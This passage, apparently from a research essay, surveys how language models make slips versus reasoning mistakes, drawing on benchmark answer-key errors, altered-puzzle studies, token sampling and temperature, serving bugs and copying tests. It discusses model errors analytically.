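| PaLM (540 billion) | 56.9% | 58.6% | 1.7 | 3% |
| Codex | 63.1% | 65.4% | 2.3 | 4% |

Among correctly planned solutions, the share ruined by an arithmetic error fell from over a third to a few percent as models improved, even though the better models also planned harder problems correctly. The gain from the calculator still hardly changes from model to model, because UL2, the worst of them, rarely had a correct plan for bad arithmetic to spoil.

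On MAWPS, a set of easier problems, the decline is visible without any correction. The calculator added 23.6 points to UL2's accuracy and 11.4 to LaMDA's, but less than one point for each of the other three models. The models differ in training as well as size, so size alone may not explain the decline.

Wei and colleagues also compared two sizes of PaLM. They read 45 wrong answers by PaLM 62B, of which 20 were misunderstandings, 18 had a missing step and 7 had other faults such as repetitive text. On the same problems, PaLM 540B avoided a substantial portion of the errors in every group. For example, the smaller model left a $4 tip out of a grocery bill, and the larger one included it. When asked how many 6-inch pieces a 4-foot wire would make, the smaller model multiplied 4 feet by 6 inches, while the larger one converted the feet to inches and divided.

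A larger model fixed both omissions and misunderstandings. But the sample contains only problems the smaller model failed, so it leaves out any new errors the larger model made.

### When the answer key is wrong

By early 2025, leading models scored about 95% on GSM8K. The questions are so easy for these models that the remaining 5% could be slips, or could reflect problems with the test. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked how many of the errors on such tests were the models' fault.

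The researchers took questions from 15 established benchmarks and gave each question to several leading models. Whenever any model's answer differed from the key, the researchers read the question. They corrected the key if it was wrong and deleted the question if it was ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. Of 300 GSM8K questions, they deleted 26 and corrected the answer to one.

Some wrong answer keys make a correct answer look like a slip. In one question, Jake brings 6 balloons to the park and buys 3 more there, and the model has to give the number he brought. The key listed 9, so a model that correctly answered 6 would seem to have forgotten to add the other 3. In another, the model has to count the days between 29 September and 10 October. The key listed 12, so the correct answer of 11 would look like a counting slip.

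Faulty questions and answer keys caused 77% of the models' apparent errors on SVAMP (another set of simple word problems), 48% on GSM8K and only 5% on high-school maths. On SVAMP, the average model had 18.8 errors (about 6%) on the original 300 questions, but only 4.3 (about 1.6%) on the 273 that remained after the faulty ones were removed.

Wrong answer keys can make the slip rate measured on a nearly solved benchmark several times too high. They also make improvement look smaller, because the keys stay wrong as models get better. Suppose 5 questions in 100 have wrong keys, and a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong every time. If its real errors fall from 5 to 1, its measured errors fall only from 10 to 6, so an 80% reduction looks like 40%. Five of the remaining six errors come from the keys, but they look like careless mistakes that persist however much models improve.

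The cleaning was not perfect either. If every model agreed with a wrong key, nobody looked at the question.

### The errors that survived cleaning

Vendrow and colleagues verified every remaining error by hand. Almost every model still made errors on almost every benchmark, although more capable models generally made fewer. The table compares weaker and stronger models from the same developer on three of the cleaned tests. The DeepSeek pair shows the effect of training a model to think, and each of the other pairs compares a smaller model with a larger one.

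| Weaker and stronger model | Object counting (191 questions) | GSM8K (274) | High-school maths (268) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o (August) | 14, 0 | 6, 4 | 24, 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 5, 0 | 10, 3 | 43, 21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15, 9 | 11, 6 | 23, 13 |
| Mistral Small, Mistral Large | 18, 1 | 19, 3 | 62, 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 10, 0 | 3, 1 | 12, 2 |

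Object counting comes closest to a test of slips. Each question lists some possessions and asks how many are of a certain kind, which takes little planning. The models often listed the right numbers but added them incorrectly. For example, the November version of GPT-4o listed nine quantities of vegetables that add up to 14 but gave the total as 15.

In three of the four comparisons by model size, errors on object counting fell much more steeply than errors on high-school maths. If the maths errors are mostly reasoning mistakes, slips declined faster and would make up a smaller share of the remaining errors. This is only suggestive, because some of the maths errors were presumably slips too.

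One exception was OpenAI's o1-preview, a thinking model that made 15 errors in object counting, though its successor o1 made none. Even a model that answers all 191 questions correctly could still have a true error rate of about 1.5%.

Many wrong answers to easy questions were clearly the models' mistakes. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags for each of 16 invited friends because a quarter of guests don't turn up. The bags cost $2 each, so she will spend $24. Ten models answered $18, the result of allowing for the absent guests twice. In another, the price of a $20 bag of marbles rises by 20% of its *original* price every two months for three years. The answer is $92, but Llama 3.1 405B answered $532, the result of compounding the increase 18 times. Qwen 2.5 72B answered $767, which matches 20 compound increases, so it probably chose the wrong formula and also miscounted the increases.

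Vendrow and colleagues also found two faults that recurred when they generated more questions of the same type. The first appeared when models had to read a passage and say which of two events happened second. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small named the earlier event in over 85% of cases. They often worked out the order correctly and then contradicted it. For example, Mistral Small wrote that the Russians had blocked Azov first and a treaty had followed, then answered that the blockade came second. The contradiction points to a slip, even though the error was so regular.

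The second fault could be either a slip or a mistake. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's June version was asked how many six-seat buses a school would need for 4,422 students. It correctly calculated 4,422 ÷ 6 = 737, then said there is no such thing as a fraction of a bus and rounded up to 738. This was a slip if the model planned to round up only when there was a remainder, but did it here out of habit. It was a mistake if the model planned to add one bus after any division, because it then correctly followed a bad rule. The written solution fits both readings, but neither explains why the error appeared in about 20% of similar questions whose answer was a prime number and less often when the answer had more divisors.

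Newer models make errors that are just as hard to classify. *Opus 4.6’s Simple Reasoning Errors in the Wild*, one user's collection of anecdotes, describes Claude Opus 4.6 comparing two contracts. Under one of them, B pays A a lump sum and keeps all later revenue. The model correctly wrote that A would have no continuing stake in the venture's success, but then added that A would bear all the risk if sales disappointed, when in fact B would. The model may have written the wrong letter or misunderstood who bore the risk.

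### Error types across 83 models

Reading every wrong answer by hand is slow, so recent studies have used other models to do it. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) sorted about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. For each failure, a judge model received the question, the wrong answer and, where available, a reference answer and correct answers by other models. It listed what a correct solution required, checked the wrong answer against each item, and described the first major error. A language model then grouped these descriptions into 17 categories.

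Logical reasoning errors were the most common, followed by two slip-like categories, missing required elements and computation errors. Counting errors ranked eighth and unit conversion errors fifteenth.

But the categories only roughly match the psychological ones. "Computation error" covers faulty derivations as well as miscalculations. "Missing required element" includes forgotten details, which are lapses, but also answers that ignore an instruction, perhaps because the model misunderstood it. "Answer selection error" may be the closest match to a slip, since it includes cases where a model solves the problem and then picks the wrong option.

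Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that model versions and families had distinct patterns of error. These patterns show what share of a model's errors were of each type, not how often the model made them. Because the judge recorded only the first major error, an early misreading could hide a later slip.

*Scheherazade* (2024), a study of chained maths problems, examined a sample of model errors. All of GPT-4o's were misunderstandings, while o1-preview's were more varied. One proposed explanation is that GPT-4o went wrong too early for other kinds of error to appear.

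### Near-misses on grid puzzles

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, tried a more rigorous way to identify what went wrong. They used ARC, a collection of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. These puzzles are harder than school arithmetic, but each answer is a whole grid, which reveals a lot about how the solver reached it.

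The researchers started with a short program that applies the correct rule. For each wrong answer, they had a language model suggest edits to a few lines of the program, then ran the edited version. They kept it only if it reproduced the wrong grid, allowing one or two mismatched cells in larger grids. They found such a program for about half of people's errors and between 51% and 63% of models' errors. Another language model then compared each edited program with the original and classified the difference.

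The researchers first set aside near-misses, meaning answers with at most two wrong cells in a grid of ten or more. They attributed people's near-misses to procedural errors such as misplaced clicks. A language model can similarly write the wrong number in a cell, so near-misses are the best available count of slips in the study.

One of the models, GPT-OSS-120B, has a setting for how much it reasons before answering, so the amount of reasoning can be varied while the model stays the same. The last three rows below are calculated from the published counts.

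| GPT-OSS-120B, 4,160 answers per setting | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 1,041 | 2,120 | 3,007 |
| Near-misses | 61 | 84 | 54 |
| Near-misses as a share of wrong grids | 2.0% | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| Near-misses per 100 answers | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Near-misses as a share of near-misses and correct answers | 5.5% | 3.8% | 1.8% |

Slips were about as common per answer at high effort as at low, though their share of the wrong grids more than tripled. At low effort the model seldom found the rule, so it had few chances to slip while applying it. If a near-miss means that the model had the right rule, its chance of slipping while applying that rule fell by two-thirds at high effort. In the calculator results from 2022, the rate of slips per question also stayed flat, while the rate among correct plans fell steeply.

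Some near-misses may come from a slightly wrong rule, which would make them mistakes rather than slips. The 7.3% share also leaves out 411 failures at high effort in which the model produced no valid grid or didn't finish. Including them lowers the share to 4.7%, which is still more than double the share at low effort.

Among the remaining errors, the largest category was choosing the wrong feature, such as colouring the rightmost object when the rule called for the rarest one. This is clearly a reasoning mistake, and it accounted for 45% of people's classified errors. On puzzles that people and every model setting had failed at least once, its share of GPT-OSS-120B's errors rose from 43% at low effort to 62% at high effort. It also made up 64% of the errors by Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate model in the study.

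Two categories of error are closer to slips. In a "partial program", part of the rule is missing, and in a "boundary" error, a quantity is off by a small amount, usually one. Across all puzzles, partial programs made up about 10% of GPT-OSS-120B's classified errors at every level of reasoning effort, and boundary errors made up under 2%. Total errors fell sharply with more reasoning, so both kinds became rarer at about the same rate as errors in general.

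Even when a program reproduces the solver's grid exactly, we can't always tell whether the error was a lapse or a mistake. Suppose the rule is to expand a dot into a 3 × 3 square of a new colour, and the solver leaves the centre in its old colour. The solver may have forgotten to fill the centre, or may have believed that only the surrounding cells should change. The programs for these two explanations produce identical grids. When LeGris and colleagues tested their method on 148 artificial errors of known type, it categorised at most 76% correctly. Even when given the true programs, the classifier labelled only 85% correctly, and ambiguities like this one caused most of the further drop.

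About 12% of human errors involved skipping a single drawing or recolouring step, compared with 2% to 9% of the models' errors.

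## When a familiar answer displaces the intended one

Claude 3.5 Sonnet needlessly rounded 737 buses up to 738, which resembles what Norman called a capture error, in which a familiar action replaces the intended one. A language model makes this kind of error when it follows a common pattern in its training text although the instruction calls for something else. The error is a slip only if the model can follow the instruction and has understood it, and whether it understood is hard to check.

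### Habit against instruction

In its initial training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, so it learns which continuations are common. Suppose a user asks it to end "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" with "heavy" instead. To follow the instruction, the model must write "heavy" after "grow", even though "fonder" is the more common continuation in its training text.

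McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, describe this kind of conflict with Bayes' rule. For a choice between two words, the rule gives

odds of "heavy" = [P(prompt | heavy) / P(prompt | fonder)] × [P(heavy) / P(fonder)]

The first ratio is how strongly the prompt points to "heavy", and the second is how common "heavy" is in general compared with "fonder". If the model were certain what the prompt required, the first ratio would be infinite and the second would not matter. Some uncertainty usually remains, so a common word has an advantage even when only one answer is correct. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that a model calculates the two ratios separately.

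More capable models may know the saying better and also follow instructions better. With invented numbers:

| Model | Habit favours "fonder" by | Instruction favours "heavy" by | Chance of "heavy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 67% |
| Medium | 100 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 33% |
| Large | 1,000 to 1 | 5,000 to 1 | 83% |

The medium model does worse than the small one because its tendency to give the familiar answer has grown faster than its ability to follow the instruction. Capture errors can therefore become more common and then rarer as models improve.

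### Decoding unlikely sentences

McCoy and colleagues tested the idea with shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Decoding works letter by letter, so a likely sentence should be no easier than an unlikely one. The researchers took 100 sentences from a news service, made a second set by swapping in improbable words, and a third by shuffling the words of the second.

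GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the original sentences but only 13% of the shuffled ones. The errors most like capture errors came when the researchers replaced one word of a likely sentence with a similarly spelt word that did not fit. GPT-4 decoded "their owl" in "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" as "their own", and decoded names that "were chanted" as names that "were changed". Both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 produced the more natural sentence more often than the correct one.

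When decoding shift ciphers, GPT-4 got 82% of sentences right with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2, which is much rarer online. With a shift of 10, it sometimes wrote famous lines such as "To be or not to be". These familiar answers were not slips, because GPT-4 could hardly decode a shift of 10.

A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early thinking model. Compared with GPT-4, decoding errors per 100 sentences fell from 49 to 8 for the most likely sentences and from 87 to 53 for the least likely. In a test with equal numbers of each, the unlikely sentences would have accounted for 87% of o1-preview's errors, up from 64% of GPT-4's. Training to reason probably explains much of the improvement, but OpenAI has not published exactly how o1 works, so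 other differences may have contributed.

The model also did far better than GPT-4 on unusual versions of a task. GPT-4 correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 76% of the time, but from the second letters only 3% of the time. o1-preview managed 100% and 99.9%, although it used many more tokens on the second-letter version. The gap between common and unusual versions returned on harder tasks, such as sorting words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

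### Larger models that did worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe the 11 winning tasks, three of which set a habit against a plain instruction:

- Resisting Correction asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including an oddity such as "prios" for "priors".
- Memo Trap asks for a well-known saying with a different ending, as in the "heavy" example.
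- Redefine gives a familiar symbol a new meaning. If π is now 462, its first digit is 4.

The researchers gave each model two possible answers and recorded which one it assigned the higher probability. Human checkers agreed with the intended answer in every case sampled from these tasks, but larger models generally did worse. On Memo Trap, GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. In two model families, training models to follow instructions made the decline on Resisting Correction steeper. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt.

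Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the same tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest PaLM model used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. The table gives accuracy by number of parameters.

| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | 540 billion, with one worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% | 98.4% |
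| Memo Trap | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% | 57.8% |
| Redefine | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% | 69.1% |

Accuracy fell and then partly recovered on the first two tasks, but it kept falling on Redefine. Guessing would give 50%, so the smallest model's score on Memo Trap may not reflect any ability to follow the instruction. Its score on Resisting Correction is too high to come from guessing, so the 8-billion-parameter model was worse at something the smallest model could do.

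The standard prompt for Resisting Correction includes examples of repeated sentences, but none of them contains an error, so they don't show whether to preserve one. When the prompt also includes an example that preserves an error, the largest model scores almost perfectly (last column). Many of its failures with the standard prompt may have been reasonable misreadings of the request, which would make them mistakes rather than slips. But the added example could also have directly weakened the model's habit of correcting errors, so the improvement doesn't rule out slips.

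These models are long obsolete, and recent tests differ from the originals. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) includes strings of only two symbols, such as 0 and 1, where there is no familiar sentence for a model to write instead. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (2026), which tested eight models that interpret images or video, is a loose modern analogue of the tests with redefined symbols. When the researchers made the stated scale ten times larger, a typical model's answers grew only about fivefold. The models followed the new scale least on ordinary internet footage and, in nearly all cases, most when the researchers had removed the background. One plausible reason is that familiar surroundings suggest a familiar size.

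### Altered puzzles and riddles

Newer evidence on habit comes mainly from well-known puzzles with a detail changed. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made small edits to 97 puzzles so that the answers became obvious. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some mathematics. The edited version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all of them turn maroon.

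Every model did worse on the easy versions. The researchers also counted the wrong answers that almost exactly reproduced the solution to the original puzzle. The shares below are calculated from their results.

| Model | Wrong on edited puzzles (of 97) | Wrong with the original solution | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78 | 31 | 40% |
| o1 | 39 | 22 | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80 | 40 | 50% |
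| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 | 20 | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70 | 26 | 37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 | 14 | 28% |

In all three pairs, the later model reproduced the original solution less often. These reproductions made up a larger share of the later model's wrong answers in the OpenAI and Google pairs, and a smaller share in the Anthropic pair. The Claude models ran without thinking, so that pair compares model generations, while the other two pairs also involve training to reason.

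Malek and colleagues then rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles in a new setting, for example by turning the chameleons into football fans who switch teams. Every model improved, with GPT-4o rising from 33% to 52% and o3 from 75% to 80%. The familiar wording had therefore kept the models from solving at least some problems that they were able to solve. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports a similar pattern on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles.

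In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 30 riddles and on versions with the trick removed. In one riddle, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket. The solution is that the last person took the basket with the egg still in it. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so no trick is needed.

Nine models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, with 80.5% against 50.5% on the real ones. In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick. To test how well each model had memorised the real riddles, the researchers also gave it the first 40% of each one and asked it to continue word for word.

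| Model | Real riddles | Altered riddles | Riddles recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 62% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 30% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 47% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 44% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 48% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 91% | 43% |

Claude Opus, the larger and slightly newer of the two Claude models, did much better than Haiku on the real riddles and much worse on the altered ones. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to fail the altered version. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many riddles as Opus and rarely failed the altered versions, so memorising a riddle does not always lead to this mistake. GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-4.1.

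Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used a thinking mode. But they switched it off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models on default settings, so hidden reasoning may have helped Gemini.

### Thinking can strengthen the habit

Malek and colleagues found that thinking models generally did better on the edited puzzles, but most of their comparisons were between quite different models. In the most closely matched pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 53% on the 64 edited puzzles and its thinking version scored 36%.

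*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) mostly compared the same model with thinking on and off. Its 80 altered puzzles include a version of Fibonacci's rabbit problem in which the first pair is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. Turning thinking on lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the puzzles from 68% to 37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 73% to 53%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy stayed at about 66%.

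The researchers also tried to separate misreading from other failures. A judge model read the early part of each solution and decided whether it had recognised the puzzle's conditions. Combining those judgements with the accuracy figures gives approximate numbers of wrong answers per 100 attempts:

| Model | Conditions missed: thinking off, on | Conditions recognised but answer wrong: thinking off, on |
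|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 11, 3 | 22, 59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9, 20 | 18, 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6, 6 | 28, 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 19, 2 | 27, 47 |

DeepSeek-V3 and its thinking counterpart R1 got nearly the same number of puzzles wrong, but V3 often missed the altered condition, while R1 almost always recognised it and still gave a wrong answer.

Some of these models recognised the conditions but then argued their way to the familiar answer. In the rabbit puzzle, one dismissed the literal reading as "trivial" and decided that the rabbits were only temporarily infertile. Another took the statement that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi for a typo. These errors look like capture slips, but they are mistakes because the model formed a wrong belief about what the user meant and acted on it. Longer reasoning leaves more room for such arguments.

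Two attempted remedies suggest that these errors have more than one cause. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B scored 30% on altered problems from a mathematics competition. Hints, such as an assurance that the question contained no typing errors, raised this to 43% at best, so suspecting a mistake by the user probably caused some of the errors but not all. Cutting the reasoning short raised the score to 51%, but accuracy on the original competition problems fell from 73% to 29%.

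### Separating a slip from a misreading

The obvious test is to ask the model to restate the riddle before it answers. If it writes that five people took eggs and then explains how six could have done so, it has probably slipped. If it restates the riddle with six people, it has misread it, and its answer follows correctly from a false belief.

Restating the instruction may also prevent the error, because it puts the altered detail next to the answer. An experimenter could avoid this by using two separate conversations, one that asks only for the answer and one that asks only what has changed from the usual version. A model that nearly always identifies the change when asked about it but ignores it when answering is probably making capture slips. If it failed at both, that would suggest it had misread the question.

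The question "How is this possible?" also invites a trick answer, so a model that looks for one may have interpreted the request sensibly. The experimenter could add "This is not a riddle" to half of the questions. If the errors disappear from those questions, the model had probably misjudged the task. If they continue, the experimenter still has to read the reasoning, because it may repeat the instruction correctly and then dismiss it as something the user cannot have meant.

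## Misspellings, stray characters and miscopied text

In a capture error, the wrong word is a familiar one, but models also write characters that nothing in the request seems to favour, such as a Chinese word in an English sentence or one wrong digit in a long number. These errors, which look like typos, can come from a random draw, from the model giving the wrong character a high probability, or from a fault in the computers that run it. Making a model more capable doesn't reduce all three kinds of error equally.

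### Drawing the wrong token

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the right token has a probability of 99.999% at each step, the software will still draw a wrong one about once in 100,000 steps, and the model then has to continue from it. This is about as clear a slip as a language model can make, because the model's probabilities overwhelmingly favoured the right token.

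The risk grows with length, as it did in Panko's spreadsheets. If e is the probability of drawing a wrong token at each step, the same formula gives the chance of at least one wrong token among n:

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a chance e of being wrong, the chance that all n tokens are right is (1 − e)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−en) when e is small. With e = 0.00001 and n = 100,000, this is exp(−1), or about 37%, so the text has about a 63% chance of containing at least one wrong token.

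| Chance of a wrong token per step | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

*Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) similarly treats each token as either proper or improper, though it notes that correctness depends on context. The formula suits stray draws better than errors that build up over a long calculation. Raju and Netrapalli argue that errors at different points in such a calculation are correlated. They also point out that choosing a token can erase small errors, because if the model's internal calculation is slightly off but the model still chooses the right token, the next step starts from exactly the right text.

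### Temperature and truncation

The 63% figure applies only if the software samples from the model's full, unmodified distribution. Developers can change the distribution with a setting called temperature, T, which divides every score before the software converts the scores to probabilities. This raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T. If the right token is 100,000 times as likely as its only rival at T = 1, it is 10 billion times as likely at T = 0.5, and the chance of a stray draw becomes negligible. At T = 1.5 it is only about 2,150 times as likely, so a text of 100,000 tokens would contain roughly 46 stray ones. At T = 0 the software always takes the most likely token.

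The other remedy is to exclude unlikely tokens before sampling. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that even at T = 1, sampling from the full distribution can produce poor text because it occasionally picks a token from the long tail of improbable ones. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

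*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) gives a toy example in which a model has to continue "the quick brown" and the Chinese word for "fox" has a probability of over 16%. Nucleus sampling with p set to 0.7 removes the Chinese word but leaves "cube" quite likely at 21%, alongside "fox" at 50% and "dog" at 29%.

Top-p sampling is best at preventing stray tokens when the model is nearly certain. If the right token has a probability of 99.999% and p is 0.99, top-p removes every other token, so the sampler can't draw a wrong one. With the same p, it would keep both a right token at 60% and a wrong one at 30%. Top-k is cruder because it keeps k candidates however confident the model is. With sensible settings, most of the remaining wrong tokens should come from steps where the model was unsure.

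### What better training changes

A better-trained model gives the right token a higher probability, so e falls even if the settings stay the same. But ordinary training gives little reward for reducing errors that are already rare. It scores a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave the correct next token. Raising that probability from 50% to 51% improves the score about 2,200 times as much as raising it from 99.999% to 99.9999%, although the second change cuts stray draws tenfold. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* that training minimises the average error per token and doesn't guarantee that a long output is perfect.

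Developers can train a model specifically to avoid switching into the wrong language. *TLPO* (2026) describes a method that finds the first token where a reply switches, compares the most likely alternatives and adjusts the model at that point. It ignores replies with no such switch. A model trained this way could make fewer language errors without reasoning any better.

### When the model prefers the wrong token

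Lowering the temperature can't help if the wrong token is the most likely one. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined Qwen3-8B on a dataset chosen to provoke switches between languages. At points where a wrong-language token was among the candidates, it was the model's top choice 56.74% of the time. A token in the right language was in the top three 99.29% of the time, so a suitable option was usually available. The proposed remedy is to block tokens from the unwanted language during sampling.

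Long numbers and identifiers cause a different problem. Grammar and meaning help a model predict the next word in a sentence, but the next digit of a random number can't be predicted from the digits around it. Tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens, may also split such strings into many pieces, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

Splitting text into tokens can also hide the length of a string. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of 300 b's in a row, which one OpenAI tokeniser turns into 75 copies of the token "bbbb". A run of 302 becomes the same 75 tokens plus one "bb". To copy either run correctly, the model has to keep track of how many identical tokens it has written.

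Models often copy text by finding where the last few tokens appeared earlier and repeating what came next. This works well for random text, where a short sequence rarely occurs twice, but a repetitive string has many matching places. When Guo and colleagues asked Qwen3.5, with thinking off, to copy 300 b's, one reply ran to 79,984 characters. In other trials the model stopped early or returned nothing. It gave no answer in 69 of 250 trials with a single repeated letter, but answered in all 250 trials with random letters. A folder of nearly identical file paths is presumably ambiguous in the same way, though less severely.

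Guo and colleagues also proved that some simplified models must fail at this task. Once a run of identical tokens is long enough, one more repetition no longer changes the scores for the next token, because of rounding in the model's arithmetic. A model that has correctly written the whole run therefore has no signal to stop, and making it wider doesn't help. The proof doesn't cover RoPE, the method most current models use to record position, but those models fail in much the way it predicts.

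A model has slipped when it loses its place in a string it can usually copy. If it can never copy a string that long, the failure comes from a limit of its design, as when it can't add a long list of numbers without writing out the steps.

### Faults in the serving system

A sound model can also produce stray characters if the software that runs it is faulty. In August and early September 2025, three bugs intermittently made Claude's replies worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces them to different parts of the serving system:

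- A routing error sent some requests to servers configured for a much longer context. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but in the worst hour it affected 16%.
- A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in answers to English questions, and obvious syntax errors appeared in code.
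- A change to the way Claude selected tokens exposed a bug in the compiler for those chips. The software used a fast, approximate search for the likeliest tokens, and this sometimes dropped the likeliest one of all.

In the third case, a step meant to exclude bad tokens excluded the best one. The model's trained parameters had not changed, though users could easily have mistaken these errors for carelessness by the model. A comparison of Claude with an older model in those weeks might have measured server faults rather than differences between the models.

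Serving can also change a reply when nothing is broken. Even at a temperature of zero, identical requests often produce different text. In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines attributed this to changes in batch size (quoted in Willison, 2025). Servers process requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the computer adds numbers, and because it rounds as it goes, a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one ranks first.

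Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different replies in the company's experiment. All 1,000 matched once the calculation no longer depended on batch size, though the fix added about 34% to the running time. The replies described the physicist Richard Feynman and were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, so a difference between two replies is not necessarily an error. Rounding differences caused by batch size can't explain a stray Thai character where the right token was much more probable than any other.

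An investigator who can see the model's probabilities and repeat the request has a reasonable chance of telling the sources apart:

| Source of the wrong token | Its probability in a sound system | Repeat at temperature zero | Repeat on a sound server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlucky draw | Very low | Error disappears | Error rarely recurs |
| The model's own preference | High | Error usually recurs | Error usually recurs |
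| Serving fault | Usually low | Error may recur | Error disappears |

### How often models miscopy

Copying tests, like the adding task, supply everything the model needs. Haque and colleagues gave 11 open models lists of numbers with 20 decimal places, and asked for Python code that assigned each number to its own variable. Each model had 200 attempts at each list length. A program then checked whether every number appeared exactly in the code. These are the results for five of the models:

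| Model | Flawless copies of 100 numbers | Numbers copied, list of 100 | Numbers copied, list of 300 | Numbers copied, list of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 94.5% | 99.69% | 11.3% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 99.67% | 23.2% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 94.5% | 97.38% | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 99.0% | 99.85% | 52.9% | 25.9% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 100% | 100% | 73.9% | 35.9% |

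The larger gpt-oss model did better at every length. The two Llama models missed almost the same fraction of numbers in the lists of 100, yet the larger one produced a flawless copy much less often. Judging by the averages, it typically missed a single number in each flawed copy, while the 3B model had fewer flawed copies but missed five or six numbers in each. The larger model's errors therefore look like isolated slips, while the 3B model's look more like losing its place in the list.

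DeepSeek-R1 70B, a thinking model built on a 70B Llama model, produced more flawless copies than Llama 3.3 70B. But when it failed on a list of 100 numbers, it missed almost half of them on average. Size predicted copying accuracy poorly across model families. For example, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, with 236 billion parameters, never copied a list of 100 numbers without an error.

No model copied a list of 300 or 500 numbers perfectly, but I think this is weak evidence of copying slips. The best attempts by gpt-oss 120B contained 269 numbers from the list of 300 and 271 from the list of 500. Such similar totals suggest the replies hit a length limit. Haque and colleagues also consider this likely, though they lacked the output lengths to confirm it. Many other replies to the long lists contained none of the numbers, which typing errors are unlikely to explain.

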